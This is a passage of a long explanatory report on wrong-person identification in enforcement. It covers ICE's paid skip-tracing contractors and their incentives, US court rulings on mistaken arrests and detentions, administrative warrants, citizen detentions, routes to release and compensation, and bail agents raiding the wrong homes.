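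One encouraging result from real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which calls about possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding the computer needed a supervisor's approval.

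Those staff had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. I would not expect the same from an officer who sees only an address and a number.

 

An agency can improve review by having officers write down what the case file supports before they see the software's answer. It can also test how well reviewers catch errors by planting wrong matches among the real records. If 5% of records are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, about 2% of all records will probably still be wrong after review.

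### ICE's skip-tracing programme

How carefully officers and contractors check also depends on what they are paid for. The clearest public example is ICE's programme of paying private firms to find immigrants and verify their addresses.

ICE set out its plans in a request for information, *Skip Tracing / Process Serving*, and gave firms until 5 November 2025 to respond. Each firm would get about 10,000 cases, and ICE asked for prices in steps of 10,000 up to 1 million. The firm would search all its available databases before visiting anyone, and ICE recommended using several sources for "a high confidence level". The firm could then watch or visit the person's home, or their workplace if it couldn't find a home. For each visit, it would have to provide a written account and either time-stamped photographs or an explanation of why photographs weren't appropriate. Results would be due within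 90 days.

The draft pay scheme had bonuses for verifying an address on the first attempt, for reporting quickly (within 48 hours, for example) and for finishing at least 90% of the caseload. It also proposed rewards for clear documentation and "minimal errors or discrepancies".

ICE first capped the plan's budget at $180 million, according to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants*. By late November it had dropped the cap and raised the monthly batch to as many as 50,000 cases, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents*. Firms would earn a fixed price per case, plus bonuses for speed and accuracy.

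By December, ICE had hired ten contractors, including private investigators, a private prison company and firms that had worked for spy agencies and the military (The Intercept, 2025). *ICE taps GEO Group subsidiary to track immigrants in $121 million deal* (Janoski, 2026) covers one of the largest awards. In August 2026, ICE placed new orders with 14 firms, each about three times the size of the firm's first order, according to contract records reviewed by the group Project Salt Box. Capgemini Government Solutions got the largest order, $14.5 million, while Enprovera's rose from $34,552 to $103,656 (La Opinión, *ICE triplica el gasto y destina $57.1 millones a empresas que rastrean*, 2026).

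| When | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $180 million | The cap on the first plan |
| Late November 2025 | $281.25 million | The most that one contractor could earn after ICE dropped the cap |
| January 2026 | $1.2 billion | The possible total for 13 firms over two years |
| January 2026 | $121 million | The deal with the GEO Group subsidiary |
| August 2026 | $57.1 million | New orders to 14 firms |

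Most of these figures are upper limits, and only the August figure is a total of orders placed. The programme was still expanding then.

ICE's contractors also recruit individuals. 404 Media's *Contractor Recruiting People on LinkedIn to Physically Track Immigrants for ICE* described a pilot that would pay former police and military officers $300 for each address they verified in person. Recruits would get vehicles for surveillance, and nothing indicated they had to be licensed investigators. If each verification cost $300, the August orders would pay for about 190,000 addresses, though ICE hasn't published its prices per case.

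### What a visit can verify

ICE's case for physical checks is reasonable. A visitor can discover that a building is a shelter, that another family's name is on the letterbox or that the target's car is never there. Officers who know this beforehand are less likely to raid the wrong home. ICE said the performance bonuses were meant to encourage "accuracy, efficiency, and professionalism", and a firm that loses money for errors has a reason to check carefully.

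The value of a visit depends on what the visitor sees. If an investigator with a photograph of the target watches them come home on two evenings, that is strong evidence that they live there, and it doesn't rely on data broker records. A time-stamped photograph of the house shows only that someone went there, because the house would look the same if the target had moved out a year earlier.

ICE's draft also used "verify" broadly, to cover finding the person, confirming the address, establishing that the address was wrong, and even making an inconclusive visit. A firm that gets credit for honestly reporting an inconclusive visit has less reason to invent a confirmation. But an officer who later sees "verified" beside an address will probably assume that somebody confirmed it, so the record also has to show the result of the visit.

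The November changes gave contractors exported case files instead of direct access to agency systems. This limits who can see sensitive records, but it also prevents contractors from checking whether ICE has already lodged a detainer for the target at a prison. ICE has to check this before it sends the case out and again when the case comes back, up to 90 days later. The draft also barred firms from discussing the nature of a case with anyone else, so they could ask a landlord who rents the house but not explain why they wanted to know.

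### What speed pay does to checking

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* summarises an analysis by Steven Hubbard of the American Immigration Council, a group that advocates for immigrants. Firms get bonuses for verifying a location within one or two weeks, and Hubbard argues that this puts accuracy and due process at risk. The council found no public details of which databases the firms use or how anyone vets the information or corrects errors. The Intercept (2025) reported that ICE expects contractors to bring their own skip-tracing tools, so data quality may vary between firms. Biometric Update notes that firms are also adding automation to this work.

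ICE officials told contractors that "the overall desire is to complete cases as quickly as possible", according to Washington Post reporting quoted in The Marshall Project's *DHS Paying Local Police Millions in Quieter Approach to Immigration Enforcement*. In January, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, introduced a bill to stop DHS from outsourcing such work to private firms. But public officers can have similar incentives. The same article cites an analysis by the advocacy group FWD.us, which found that ICE had paid or set aside more than $170 million for local police who located people on its lists.

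Thorough checking is expensive because the batches are large. A firm that receives 50,000 cases in a month and spends one hour on each, including travel, needs about 300 full-time staff. At ten minutes per case, it needs about 50, but they have no time for visits.

A penalty for wrong addresses may have to be large before checking saves a firm money. Suppose a firm earns $300 per address and one address in ten is wrong. An extra check that catches every wrong address costs $40 per address in wages, plus an average of $30 in lost fees because the firm can't bill for the addresses it rejects. If ICE would otherwise discover half of the wrong addresses, the firm saves money by checking only if the penalty for each one discovered is more than $1,400 ($70 divided by the 0.05 chance that an address is wrong and ICE discovers it). All these numbers except the $300 are invented, but they show why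 a bonus for "minimal errors" may do little unless ICE looks for errors and penalizes firms heavily for them.

Speed can help accuracy, since a target may move between the visit and the arrest. But a bonus that runs from the day the firm receives the case doesn't reward a short gap between the two. If officers go to the house on day 90, a visit on day 85 is better evidence than one on day 2. ICE could shorten the gap by paying firms to report soon after each visit and sending officers soon after each report.

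Neither ICE nor its critics have published error rates for the programme, so it isn't known whether the visits prevent more mistakes than the bonuses cause. ICE could find out by sending a second investigator, who doesn't know the first one's result, to a few hundred randomly chosen addresses. If the addresses that earned a speed bonus were wrong more often than the others, after allowing for how hard each case was, the critics would be right about the incentive.

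## Arrest and detention of the wrong person

In the US, an arrest can be lawful even if the person arrested has nothing to do with the case. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Supreme Court has held that such a mistake can be reasonable. Someone arrested by mistake may want release, compensation and a corrected record, and has to pursue each separately.

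### Reasonable mistakes about people and homes

The main precedent on arresting the wrong person is Hill v. California (1971). Los Angeles police had good grounds to arrest Archie Hill for robbery because two men caught in his car had confessed and named him. Officers checked his address and description, then went to his flat without a warrant. The man who answered the door matched the description. He said he was Miller and showed identification, but he also denied knowing of any guns in the flat while a pistol lay in plain view. The officers arrested him, searched the flat and found evidence that helped convict Hill.

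The Supreme Court upheld Miller's arrest. If police have probable cause to arrest one person and reasonably mistake someone else for that person, the arrest is valid. The Court noted that suspects often give false names, so the officers did not have to accept Miller's papers and let him go.

The officers in Hill relied on more than a resemblance. They found the man they arrested in the target's home, near a gun, and his story seemed false. An officer with only a weak match has a weaker defence. In a Kentucky case, for example, a judge let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue over an allegedly unchecked face match.

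Maryland v. Garrison (1987) applies similar reasoning to homes. Baltimore police had a warrant to search Lawrence McWebb and the third-floor flat at 2036 Park Avenue. An officer had looked at the building and checked with the electricity company, which listed the third floor under McWebb's name. The floor had two flats, and the police realised this only after they had entered Harold Garrison's and found heroin. Maryland prosecuted Garrison for the heroin.

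The Court allowed the evidence because the police had made a reasonable effort to find out what was on the third floor. But it held that officers must stop searching once they know, or should know, that they may be in the wrong home. Officers who ignore signs such as a denial at the door, a second doorbell or another family's post can therefore no longer defend their mistake as reasonable.

Courts can be lenient about what counts as reasonable. A detective in St Louis County, Missouri, was looking for suspects in a violent carjacking. Apple's Find My app showed a pair of AirPods from the stolen vehicle at a family's address, and a SWAT team broke down the door and pointed weapons at the parents and their five children. The earbuds were in the street outside. According to Law360's *SWAT Search Of Innocent Family's Home Legal, 8th Circ. Says*, the appeals court held that a warrant application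 must be truthful but need not be correct. The family's lawyer objected that the issuing judge had been told the earbuds were in the house. A location reading that cannot distinguish a house from the road in front of it is at best a lead to the house, and the judge could have considered that if the application had explained it.

### David Sosa

David Sosa, who worked on aircraft engines in Martin County, Florida, shared his name with a man wanted on a 1992 warrant from Harris County, Texas. The wanted man had a conviction for selling crack cocaine. The Eleventh Circuit's *David Sosa v. Martin County, Florida* (2023) recounts the events and takes the Florida man's allegations as true because a lower court had dismissed his lawsuit before trial.

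In November 2014 a deputy stopped Sosa for a traffic violation, ran his name and found the Texas warrant. Sosa pointed out that his date of birth, height and weight differed from the wanted man's, and that the wanted man had at least one tattoo while he had none. The stated weights were 40 pounds apart, according to Lexipol's *Sosa v. Martin County, Florida*. Deputies arrested him anyway. At the station one of them took his fingerprints, which showed that he was not the wanted man, and he was free about three hours after the arrest.

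On Friday 20 April 2018, another deputy from the same office stopped Sosa and found the same warrant. Sosa listed the differences again and said that the office had made this mistake before. The deputy arrested him and impounded his truck. At the jail, staff wrote down his details and said they would look into it. The next day he appeared before a magistrate by video. He alleges that jailers threatened him and told him not to speak to the judge. Nobody compared his fingerprints until Monday, when the jail released him.

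Almost the only evidence against David Sosa was his name. Judge Robin Rosenbaum noted in her dissent that thousands of people with that name lived in or visited the United States at the time. A match on such a common name was very weak evidence, and the different birth date suggested that he was not the wanted man.

### How long a jail can hold the wrong person

In 2021, a three-judge panel ruled that even the second arrest was a reasonable mistake, as Reason reported. The full court then considered only whether the jail had held Sosa for too long, and decided that Baker v. McCollan, a 1979 Supreme Court case, settled the question.

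In that case Leonard McCollan got a driving licence with his own photograph and his brother Linnie's details. Police arrested Leonard on drug charges and booked him as Linnie. Leonard was released on bail and apparently broke its terms, so a court issued a warrant in Linnie's name. When Linnie ran a red light, police found the warrant and arrested him. They held him over the New Year's weekend of 1972–73, until somebody compared him with a photograph of the wanted man. The Supreme Court held that three days' detention on a valid warrant did not violate the Constitution, and that officers need not investigate every claim of mistaken identity. It left open whether a much longer detention would violate the Constitution, and whether Linnie could sue under state law.

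Seven of the eleven judges in Sosa's case read Baker to mean that a detainee has no due-process claim if the warrant is valid and the detention lasts no more than three days. They gave no weight to the earlier arrest, the age of the warrant or the faster technology of 2018. One of the seven, Judge Kevin Newsom, called what happened "awful" but said that not every injustice is unconstitutional. Three other judges thought that jails can violate the Constitution by ignoring clear signs of a mistake, but ruled against Sosa because existing cases had not made this plain enough to the deputies.

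Only Rosenbaum would have let the claim proceed. She argued that the Supreme Court had found three days reasonable in Linnie McCollan's circumstances and had not set a minimum that applies to everyone. The Eleventh Circuit had earlier allowed a claim by Mary Parrott, whom a jail held for seven days in place of a fugitive 12 years older. Rosenbaum also cited four other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which had held that a nine-inch height difference, together with the detainee's protests, should prompt a fingerprint comparison.

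She estimated that checking Sosa's identity would have taken an officer less than a minute. The majority's rule is easy to apply, but it gives a jail no constitutional reason to check on Friday instead of waiting until Monday. A group of other men named David Sosa supported his petition to the Supreme Court, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Arrested the Wrong David Sosa Twice* (2023). The Court declined to hear the case.

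### Why the same warrant caught him twice

The sheriff's office did not report its mistake in 2014, according to Lexipol. The next deputy would therefore see the same information on the computer as before Sosa's release.

The warrant correctly gave the name, birth date and tattoos of the man Texas wanted, so Harris County had nothing to correct. But no record showed that the David Sosa who was arrested was a different man. As long as the warrant stays open, any deputy who searches for his name may find it. His two arrests came about three and a half years apart. If they continued at that rate and the warrant stayed open for another 20 years, he would be arrested five or six more times.

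A note linked to his driving licence number would have helped most, because both deputies looked at his licence. The note would have appeared when they needed it and would not have protected the wanted man. Officers would still have had to act on it, and ICE did not act on the warning in Peter Sean Brown's file.

### What a warrant permits at a home

A warrant is an order or authorisation to arrest or search. What it allows officers to do at a person's home depends largely on who signed it.

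| Document | Who signs it | What it permits at a home |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | A judge | Entry to the address it names and a search for what it lists |
| Criminal arrest warrant | A judge | Entry to the target's own home if officers have reason to believe the target is inside |
| Immigration warrant | An immigration official | An arrest in a public place, or inside a home if someone who lives there lets the officers in |
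| No warrant | Nobody | Entry with consent or in an emergency |

The second row matters if an address is out of date. Officers normally need a search warrant as well as the arrest warrant to look for a target in somebody else's home. A court may still excuse the entry if they reasonably but wrongly believed that the target lived there.

Immigration officers use two main administrative warrants. One is for people the government is trying to deport, and the other, Form I-205, is for people an immigration judge or other official has already ordered deported. Neither goes to a court. ICE long told its officers they could not use these warrants to enter a home, according to CBS News' *Internal memo authorizes ICE to enter homes without judicial warrants*.

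Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, reversed this in a memo dated 12 May 2025, which two whistleblowers disclosed in January 2026. Officers with a Form I-205 could now force their way in after knocking, announcing themselves and giving the people inside a reasonable chance to open the door. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes in *ICE authorizes forceful entries to residences based on administrative warrants alone* that ICE's basic training still taught the opposite. According to Lawfare, the memo offered no legal analysis, and the new policy applied everywhere except the Central District of California, where a 2024 ruling blocked it.

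The department's general counsel defended the policy in the Wall Street Journal, according to The Independent's *Democrats want to stop ICE from using administrative warrants to enter homes*. He argued that the Fourth Amendment requires a search to be reasonable but does not always require a judge's warrant, and that people in the country illegally have less protection than citizens. A weakness of this argument is that officers don't know who is inside until they enter. If the address is wrong, they may break down the door of citizens who have full protection.

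In January 2026, Jeffrey Bryan, a federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the release of Garrison Gibson, a Liberian man whom ICE had arrested after ramming his door. Davis Vanguard's *Judge Rules ICE’s Warrantless Home Entries Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the officers had only an administrative warrant. They were looking for Gibson, so the ruling concerned their authority to enter, not his identity.

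*DHS Pauses ICE Home Entries Under Admin Warrants* (Bublé, 2026) reports that in May the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a senator that he had paused ICE home entries under administrative warrants but had not revoked the policy. A judge in Washington then let a lawsuit over the policy continue because the judge found the claimed pause insufficient, according to *Judge Denies Pause In ICE Warrantless Entry Suit* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

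Requiring a judge to sign a warrant gives some protection to people at a wrong address, because the officer has to explain to an outsider why the target should be there. But the judge sees only what the officer chooses to write, and a team can still go to the wrong address even if the warrant lists the right one.

### Collateral arrests

In January 2026, armed agents broke through the front door of a Minneapolis house where Jeyli Salguero, a US citizen, was asleep with her parents and sister. They were looking for her brother, who did not live there. After half an hour they released Salguero and her mother but took away her father, who had temporary protected status, and her sister, who had no legal status. The government later deported the sister, according to ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained*.

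ICE calls an arrest "collateral" if officers were looking for somebody else. The officers come across a second person, question that person about their immigration status and arrest them based on the answers. ICE's case then does not depend on whether the officers started with the right address or face.

Chen (2026), in *ICE labeled 1,300 arrests during Operation Metro Surge as ‘collateral’*, reports that ICE recorded 3,785 arrests in Minnesota from the start of the operation in December 2025 and labelled about 1,300 of them, a little over a third, as collateral. In the previous three months, it had labelled about 19% of 528 arrests there as collateral. Collateral arrests outnumbered targeted ones in the first two weeks of the surge. The figures come from ICE data that the Deportation Data Project obtained through a public records request. ICE has called the project inaccurate but has not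 published other numbers.

Many of these arrests involved no mistake about identity. Officers may find the person they were looking for and also arrest his cousin, who happened to be in the house. In one case that Chen matched to the data, an agent stopped a car on 13 February, said he was looking for someone called Helen and checked the passengers' identification. Agents then detained three of the passengers, none of whom was called Helen. Nothing published shows whether the agents mistook one of the passengers for Helen or followed a car they connected with her.

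Other collateral arrests did begin with an identification error. Officers in Massachusetts were looking for the father of Marcelo Gomes da Silva, 18, and stopped the son on his way to volleyball practice because he was driving his father's car. A DHS spokesperson said officers had never intended to arrest him but did so because he was in the country illegally, according to Prison Legal News' *Massachusetts High Schooler Detained by ICE Caught in “Collateral Arrest”*. He was detained for six days.

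The label is also an unreliable measure of how many mistakes there were. On 14 January agents in Minnesota mistook Alfredo Aljorna, a Venezuelan, for another Latino man and chased him along a motorway. One of them then shot his roommate in the leg. Chen found an arrest matching Aljorna's labelled "targeted" in the data. If that match is right, ICE recorded at least one clear case of mistaken identity as an arrest of the intended person.

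### "The same build and likeness"

Florencio, a Guatemalan house painter, was walking home in Queens, New York, in November 2025 when masked agents surrounded him within sight of his wife and children. He ran, and they pushed him to the ground. ICE said agents stopped him because he had "the same build and likeness" as a man they wanted, according to Hogan, Adams and Chu (2026) in *There Were 430 ICE Street Arrests in the New York Area*.

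ICE and Florencio disagree about what happened next. ICE said Florencio volunteered, before agents tried to arrest him, that he had crossed the border illegally. Florencio said they had already handcuffed him and driven him to a car park, where they took his photograph and showed him pictures of the wanted man, who was from Ecuador. He said that when he told them he was Guatemalan, they replied that it didn't matter, because he had no papers either.

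Whether the arrest was lawful depends on the order of events. Under Hill, the agents could hold Florencio briefly if they had good grounds to stop the Ecuadorian and their mistake was reasonable. Once they knew that he was someone else, they needed separate grounds to keep him. His own answer could provide those grounds if he gave it freely before any arrest, but relying on it is much harder to defend if he gave it in handcuffs, after being arrested because of a common build seen on a dark street.

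Hogan and colleagues describe agents on Staten Island who were looking for a 25-year-old Mexican called Julio. They arrested a 36-year-old Guatemalan and then a 21-year-old Guatemalan, and reported each as a man "believed to be the intended target". They also arrested a 47-year-old Mexican because he had left the place they were watching. Lawyers for the immigrants say that officers arrest Latino men first and use the target as a pretext afterward. That argument has some force, because men aged 21, 36 and 47 can't all closely resemble the same 25-year-old. But the reports alone can't show whether the agents were careless or insincere.

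Stopping the wrong person is less of a setback for immigration officers than for police looking for a robber. Police have to let the wrong man go and start again, but immigration officers still record an arrest if he is deportable. The stop may not damage the deportation case either, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that immigration judges generally need not exclude evidence that officers obtained illegally. An agency that counts such arrests as successes will learn little from them about its identification errors.

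Courts have begun to limit the practice. Immigration officers can arrest someone without a warrant only if they have probable cause to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officers can get one. In a ruling unsealed in September 2026, Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong found ample evidence that agents in the Los Angeles area had been making warrantless arrests without assessing whether the person was likely to escape, according to CalMatters' *Judge* (2026). DHS replied that its arrests follow the statute and that the Supreme Court has vindicated its practices.

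Some officers write the warrant after the stop. On 29 August 2026 a team carrying another man's photograph stopped a Guatemalan worker at a petrol station in Brooklyn. Within 13 minutes they had a warrant with the worker's name on it. Judge Ramón Reyes ordered his release in October and held that the government can detain someone under the relevant law only once it has filed charges with an immigration court (Manríquez, 2026, *Judge Rules ICE Cannot Use Admin. Warrants to Detain Immigrants*). In December a federal judge in Pennsylvania also rejected a warrant that ICE had obtained after an arrest (Eakin, 2026, *Judge Says 'Process Matters' In How ICE Makes Arrests*). Rulings by individual trial judges don't bind other judges, so someone arrested in the same way in another state may get a different ruling.

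### How many citizens immigration officers detain

Immigration officers have no power to deport US citizens, so detentions of citizens are the most visible sign of error. The two existing counts of these cases measure different things.

| | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2014 to March 2020 | 20 January 2025 to 21 October 2026 |
| Whom it counts | People whom ICE's records showed to be potential citizens | Citizens whom immigration agents held against their will for any length of time |
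| Number | 674 arrested, 121 detained and 70 removed from the country | 519 held |
| Where the cases come from | ICE's own data | Social media, court records, news reports and official statements |
| What it misses | Cases in which officers never updated the citizenship field | People whom reporters could not identify, and cases at airports, near borders or under a judge's warrant |

*Immigration Enforcement* (2021), by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reports that ICE arrested 674 potential citizens, meaning people for whom officers had found evidence of citizenship. Some of them may not have been citizens. ICE also asked jails to hold at least 895 potential citizens and later cancelled about 74% of those requests. The Washington Times (2021) compared the 674 arrests with about 740,000 arrests over the same period, a rate of less than 0.1%. The true rate could be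 higher, because ICE did not require officers to correct a person's citizenship in its database after finding evidence that the entry was wrong.

ProPublica's *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents* uses a much wider definition, which includes people whom agents handcuffed for a few minutes. Roughly 300 of its cases are citizens whom agents accused of assaulting or obstructing them, often at protests. Agents may have detained these people wrongly, but generally did not mistake them for somebody else. In more than a hundred cases, agents held people because they questioned their citizenship.

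A few of the cases are plain mistakes of identity. In the Bronx, three masked agents tackled 19-year-old Jeury Concepcion because they mistook him for another man. He said that they released him far from home with his head bloodied and that one of them apologised. In Evanston, Illinois, agents injured a citizen who matched the description of someone they wanted. DHS said the man had ignored lawful commands and that agents held him only until he identified himself.

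DHS says it is "NOT arresting U.S. citizens by mistake". Matthew Elliston, an ICE official, told a conference in May 2026 that officers had arrested a citizen they believed was an illegal immigrant "zero times" under this administration, according to a recording that ProPublica obtained. Part of the disagreement is about words. DHS called the Bronx teenager "temporarily detained" but not arrested, while courts treat anyone who isn't free to leave as detained. This difference in wording cannot explain all the cases. ProPublica found that agents held 36 citizens for at least a day without access to a lawyer or their family, and that the government deported about a dozen citizens, mostly children.

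ICE should be able to publish its own count of the citizens it has detained. By February 2025 the GAO had accepted that ICE had a process for consistently recording evidence of citizenship. ProPublica reported that in October 2026 Representative Lou Correa and 39 other members of Congress asked DHS how many citizens its agents had detained. A DHS spokesperson responded by criticising the members' priorities.

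Neither count directly measures wrong-person arrests. Both leave out noncitizens like Florencio, who was not the man the agents were looking for. The GAO counted an average of about 120 arrests a year, while ProPublica's roughly 100 disputed-citizenship cases average about 60 a year. ProPublica's lower figure does not show that mistakes have become rarer, because the GAO could search ICE's records and ProPublica had to find its cases from outside the agency.

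### Getting released

Fingerprints are usually the fastest way to show that officers have the wrong person. They cleared Sosa both times, within three hours in 2014 and after three days in 2018. They also led to the release of A.T., a car-wash worker whom the Border Patrol arrested in Los Angeles in August 2025, although he said he had papers. ICE released him the same day after realising he was a permanent resident, according to CalMatters.

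The comparison has to use prints that officers took from the target, not prints misfiled under the target's name, as Brown's probably were. If the agency has no prints from the target, an old photograph or a record of scars and tattoos may be the best substitute.

Someone the agency refuses to release can file a petition for habeas corpus, which asks a court to free a person the government is holding unlawfully. The Ecuadorian passenger in the Helen stop got a release order four days after his arrest and was free the next day. ICE did not dispute the facts in his petition.

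Detainees need to find a lawyer quickly to file a petition, because it has to go to a court in the district where the person is held, and ICE often moves detainees across state lines. Florencio's wife paid $13,000 to a man who posed as a lawyer before she found a real one. That lawyer filed a petition after two months, when ICE had already moved Florencio through New Jersey and Texas to New Mexico. He was back in Queens by late March 2026. According to Hogan and colleagues, only about one in ten arrested immigrants filed a petition during the five months they studied. Judges in New York and California often ordered release, while judges in Texas and Louisiana more often accepted the government's policy of mandatory detention.

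A habeas petition challenges only the detention. It doesn't compensate the person for lost time, and a release order doesn't require the agency to correct the record that led to the arrest.

### Suing for damages

People can sue state and local officers under a federal civil rights law from 1871. Officers often escape liability through qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Three judges voted against Sosa for this reason, although they believed that jails can violate the Constitution in this way. The two precedents involved seven days and three days in jail, and the judges thought a reasonable officer could not tell from them that Sosa's detention was illegal.

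The 1871 law does not cover federal officers acting on federal authority. In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed a man to sue federal drug agents personally for searching his home without a warrant, but in 2022 it refused to allow a similar claim against a Border Patrol agent. Victims of federal mistakes therefore often sue the government itself under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946.

Martin v. United States shows how hard that can be even when everyone agrees there was a mistake. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI SWAT team broke down Trina Martin's door in Atlanta and set off a stun grenade. Agents handcuffed her partner, Toi Cliatt, and held the couple at gunpoint while her seven-year-old son was in another room. The agents had a warrant for a suspected gang member's home three houses away, on a different street. They realised the error after seeing that Cliatt did not match the suspect's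 photographs and hearing Cliatt's address. The house number was on the mailbox, according to the Institute for Justice's *Martin v. United States*, written by the family's lawyers. The team then raided the right house, and its leader, Lawrence Guerra, came back to apologise.

Congress amended the Act in 1974, in response to federal agents' raids on two wrong homes in Collinsville, Illinois, so that people could sue over false arrest, assault and similar wrongs by federal law enforcement officers. But the Act still protects the government from claims over decisions that involve official discretion. The Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2024 that Guerra's preparation for the raid involved such discretion. It also held that the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, blocked the family's other claims.

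In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the second argument because the Act is itself a federal law. According to NCLA (2025), a civil liberties group that had filed a brief for the family, the Court did not decide whether the exception for discretion applied and sent the case back to the Eleventh Circuit.

On 7 October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit ruled that the government remained protected but that the family could sue Guerra himself, according to CBS News' *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid*. The judges said a jury could find that he had failed to make reasonable efforts to avoid the mistake. Guerra had blamed his personal GPS device, which he threw away soon after the raid. Phone location records did not support parts of his account of how he had prepared, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house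 raid, court rules*.

All three judges said their court's earlier decisions had forced them to protect the government, and urged the full court to reconsider those decisions. They distinguished a deliberate policy choice from a careless mistake. The distinction is sound, since failing to read a house number is not a policy choice. The family has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief* supports them. Nine years after the raid, no court had awarded them anything.

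A person must ask the agency for compensation before suing under the Act. Leo Garcia Venegas, the citizen whom immigration officers have detained three times, filed such a claim in 2025. ICE rejected it in April 2026 without giving a reason, and officers detained him for the third time about two weeks later.

State law may offer another way to sue. Hogan and colleagues report that at least five states, including New Jersey, now let people claim damages from federal agents who violate their constitutional rights. New York passed a similar law in May 2026 that applies retroactively to January 2025. In autumn 2026, Representative Teresa Leger Fernández introduced a bill in Congress to make it easier for citizens to sue over wrongful immigration arrests.

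### Correcting the source record

A person who wins a lawsuit over a mistaken arrest still has to get the database corrected, which means finding out which record caused the arrest, who controls it and which other systems hold copies. In the FBI's national crime database, only the agency that entered a warrant can change the entry, so a Florida sheriff can't amend an entry made by a Texas agency.

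The Privacy Act of 1974 lets citizens and permanent residents ask a federal agency to correct its records about them. But agencies can exempt many law enforcement files, and the Act gives no such right to most other immigrants. The GAO's finding about ICE shows an agency can fail to correct a record even when its own officers discover the error. ICE has since reminded its field officials to update a person's details when new evidence appears.

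Until the record changes, someone arrested by mistake can carry their release papers and an agency letter giving the warrant number and explaining that fingerprints ruled them out. An officer can check the letter with one call. The letter helps less if officers disregard documents. Garcia Venegas says agents repeatedly refused to accept his REAL ID, a form of driving licence that Alabama issues only to citizens and legal residents.

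### Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe

An Italian case shows how long officials can defend a mistaken identification when several agencies have a stake in it. In May 2016, police in Khartoum, Sudan, arrested a young Eritrean, Medhanie Tesfamariam Berhe. Sudan sent him to Italy in June, identified as Medhanie Yehdego Mered, an alleged people smuggler nicknamed "the General". Prosecutors linked Mered to a 2013 shipwreck off the island of Lampedusa that killed more than 360 people. Britain's National Crime Agency had helped trace the suspect and publicly celebrated the capture.

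The two men shared a nationality and a first name. Investigators had relied heavily on intercepted telephone calls, but they also had a photograph of Mered. People who knew Mered said within a day or so that Italy had the wrong man. His wife also said the prisoner was not her husband. DNA tests later linked the prisoner to Berhe's mother and showed that he was not the father of Mered's son.

Prosecutors in Palermo kept insisting that he was Mered. In July 2019, after he had spent three years in custody, a court ruled that he was Berhe. It still convicted him of aiding illegal immigration, a much less serious charge, and sentenced him to five years. The judge ordered his release because of the time he had already served.

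## Bail recovery and debt collection from the wrong person

Bail recovery agents and debt collectors are mostly private, and the law excuses their mistakes less readily than those of police officers. An officer who reasonably mistakes a stranger for the target has usually made a lawful arrest, but a bail agent's power comes from a contract, so it does not extend to a stranger who never signed it.

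### Whom a bail agent may seize

A defendant who can't afford bail can pay a bail company a fee, commonly 10% of the bail, to guarantee the full amount. If the defendant misses court, the company owes that amount unless it brings the defendant back before a deadline. It often hires a recovery agent, who typically earns a share of the bail only if they capture the defendant. An agent who is close to the deadline and has only a doubtful address therefore has a strong reason to try it.

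American courts took bail agents' powers from English common law. In *Nicolls v. Ingersoll* (1810), the New York Supreme Court reasoned that whoever stands bail has custody of the defendant and may therefore break the outer door of his house, as a sheriff may when a prisoner escapes. The US Supreme Court repeated the idea in *Taylor v. Taintor* (1872), in a passage that bail agents still quote. Under that passage, they may seize the defendant whenever they choose, follow him into another state and, if necessary, break into his house.

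The passage has less legal authority than agents suppose. Taylor was about whether a surety had to pay on a bond, and the court decided that it did. The Nevada Division of Insurance's *Taylor v Taintor Does Not Apply in Nevada* therefore classes the passage as dicta, remarks that weren't necessary to the court's decision.

Even the broadest statements of a bail agent's power to arrest concern the defendant and the defendant's own home. In *Commonwealth v. Lyon* (1998), the Norfolk Circuit Court in Virginia quoted a standard legal summary under which a surety may do whatever an officer could do with a warrant for the defendant's arrest. But an officer with an arrest warrant normally also needs a search warrant to enter someone else's home, and a private agent can't apply for one. Courts have disagreed about homes where the defendant is actually staying with friends or relatives. If the defendant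 has never lived in a house, the bail contract gives the agent no power over it or anyone inside.

States have since narrowed the power further. Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin don't allow commercial bail. California makes agents notify the local police before a planned arrest. Arizona forbids agents to enter an occupied home without the consent of the people inside. This protects a wrongly identified household particularly well because the rule applies whatever the agent believed about the address.

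### The Phoenix police chief's house

Courthouse News (2016) reported that on 4 August 2015, eleven agents from two bail recovery companies surrounded the home of Joseph Yahner, the police chief of Phoenix, Arizona, while looking for a man facing drug charges in Oklahoma. Yahner woke just before 10pm to yelling and banging at his front door.

The agents had acted on an unconfirmed social media tip, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Bondsmen storm Phoenix police chief’s home in search of fugitive*. The fugitive was a black man 6 feet 3 inches tall, and police said this description "in no way" matched anyone in the house. Fox News reported that the agents had watched the house for two hours before they moved in, but no published account says they saw the fugitive there.

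The tip was false. Investigators blamed a rival bounty hunter, Aaron Bray, who pleaded guilty to attempted computer tampering and received two years' supervised probation, according to ABC15. Brent Farley, who owned one of the two companies, was charged with criminal trespass and disorderly conduct, took a plea deal and also got two years' probation. In the FOX 10 Phoenix interview *Bounty Hunter who raided former Phoenix Police Chief's home speaks out*, he said a jury trial was too risky and that he wasn't "doing 20 years for knocking on a door". Yahner sued both men, a bail company and two other agents for trespass and assault.

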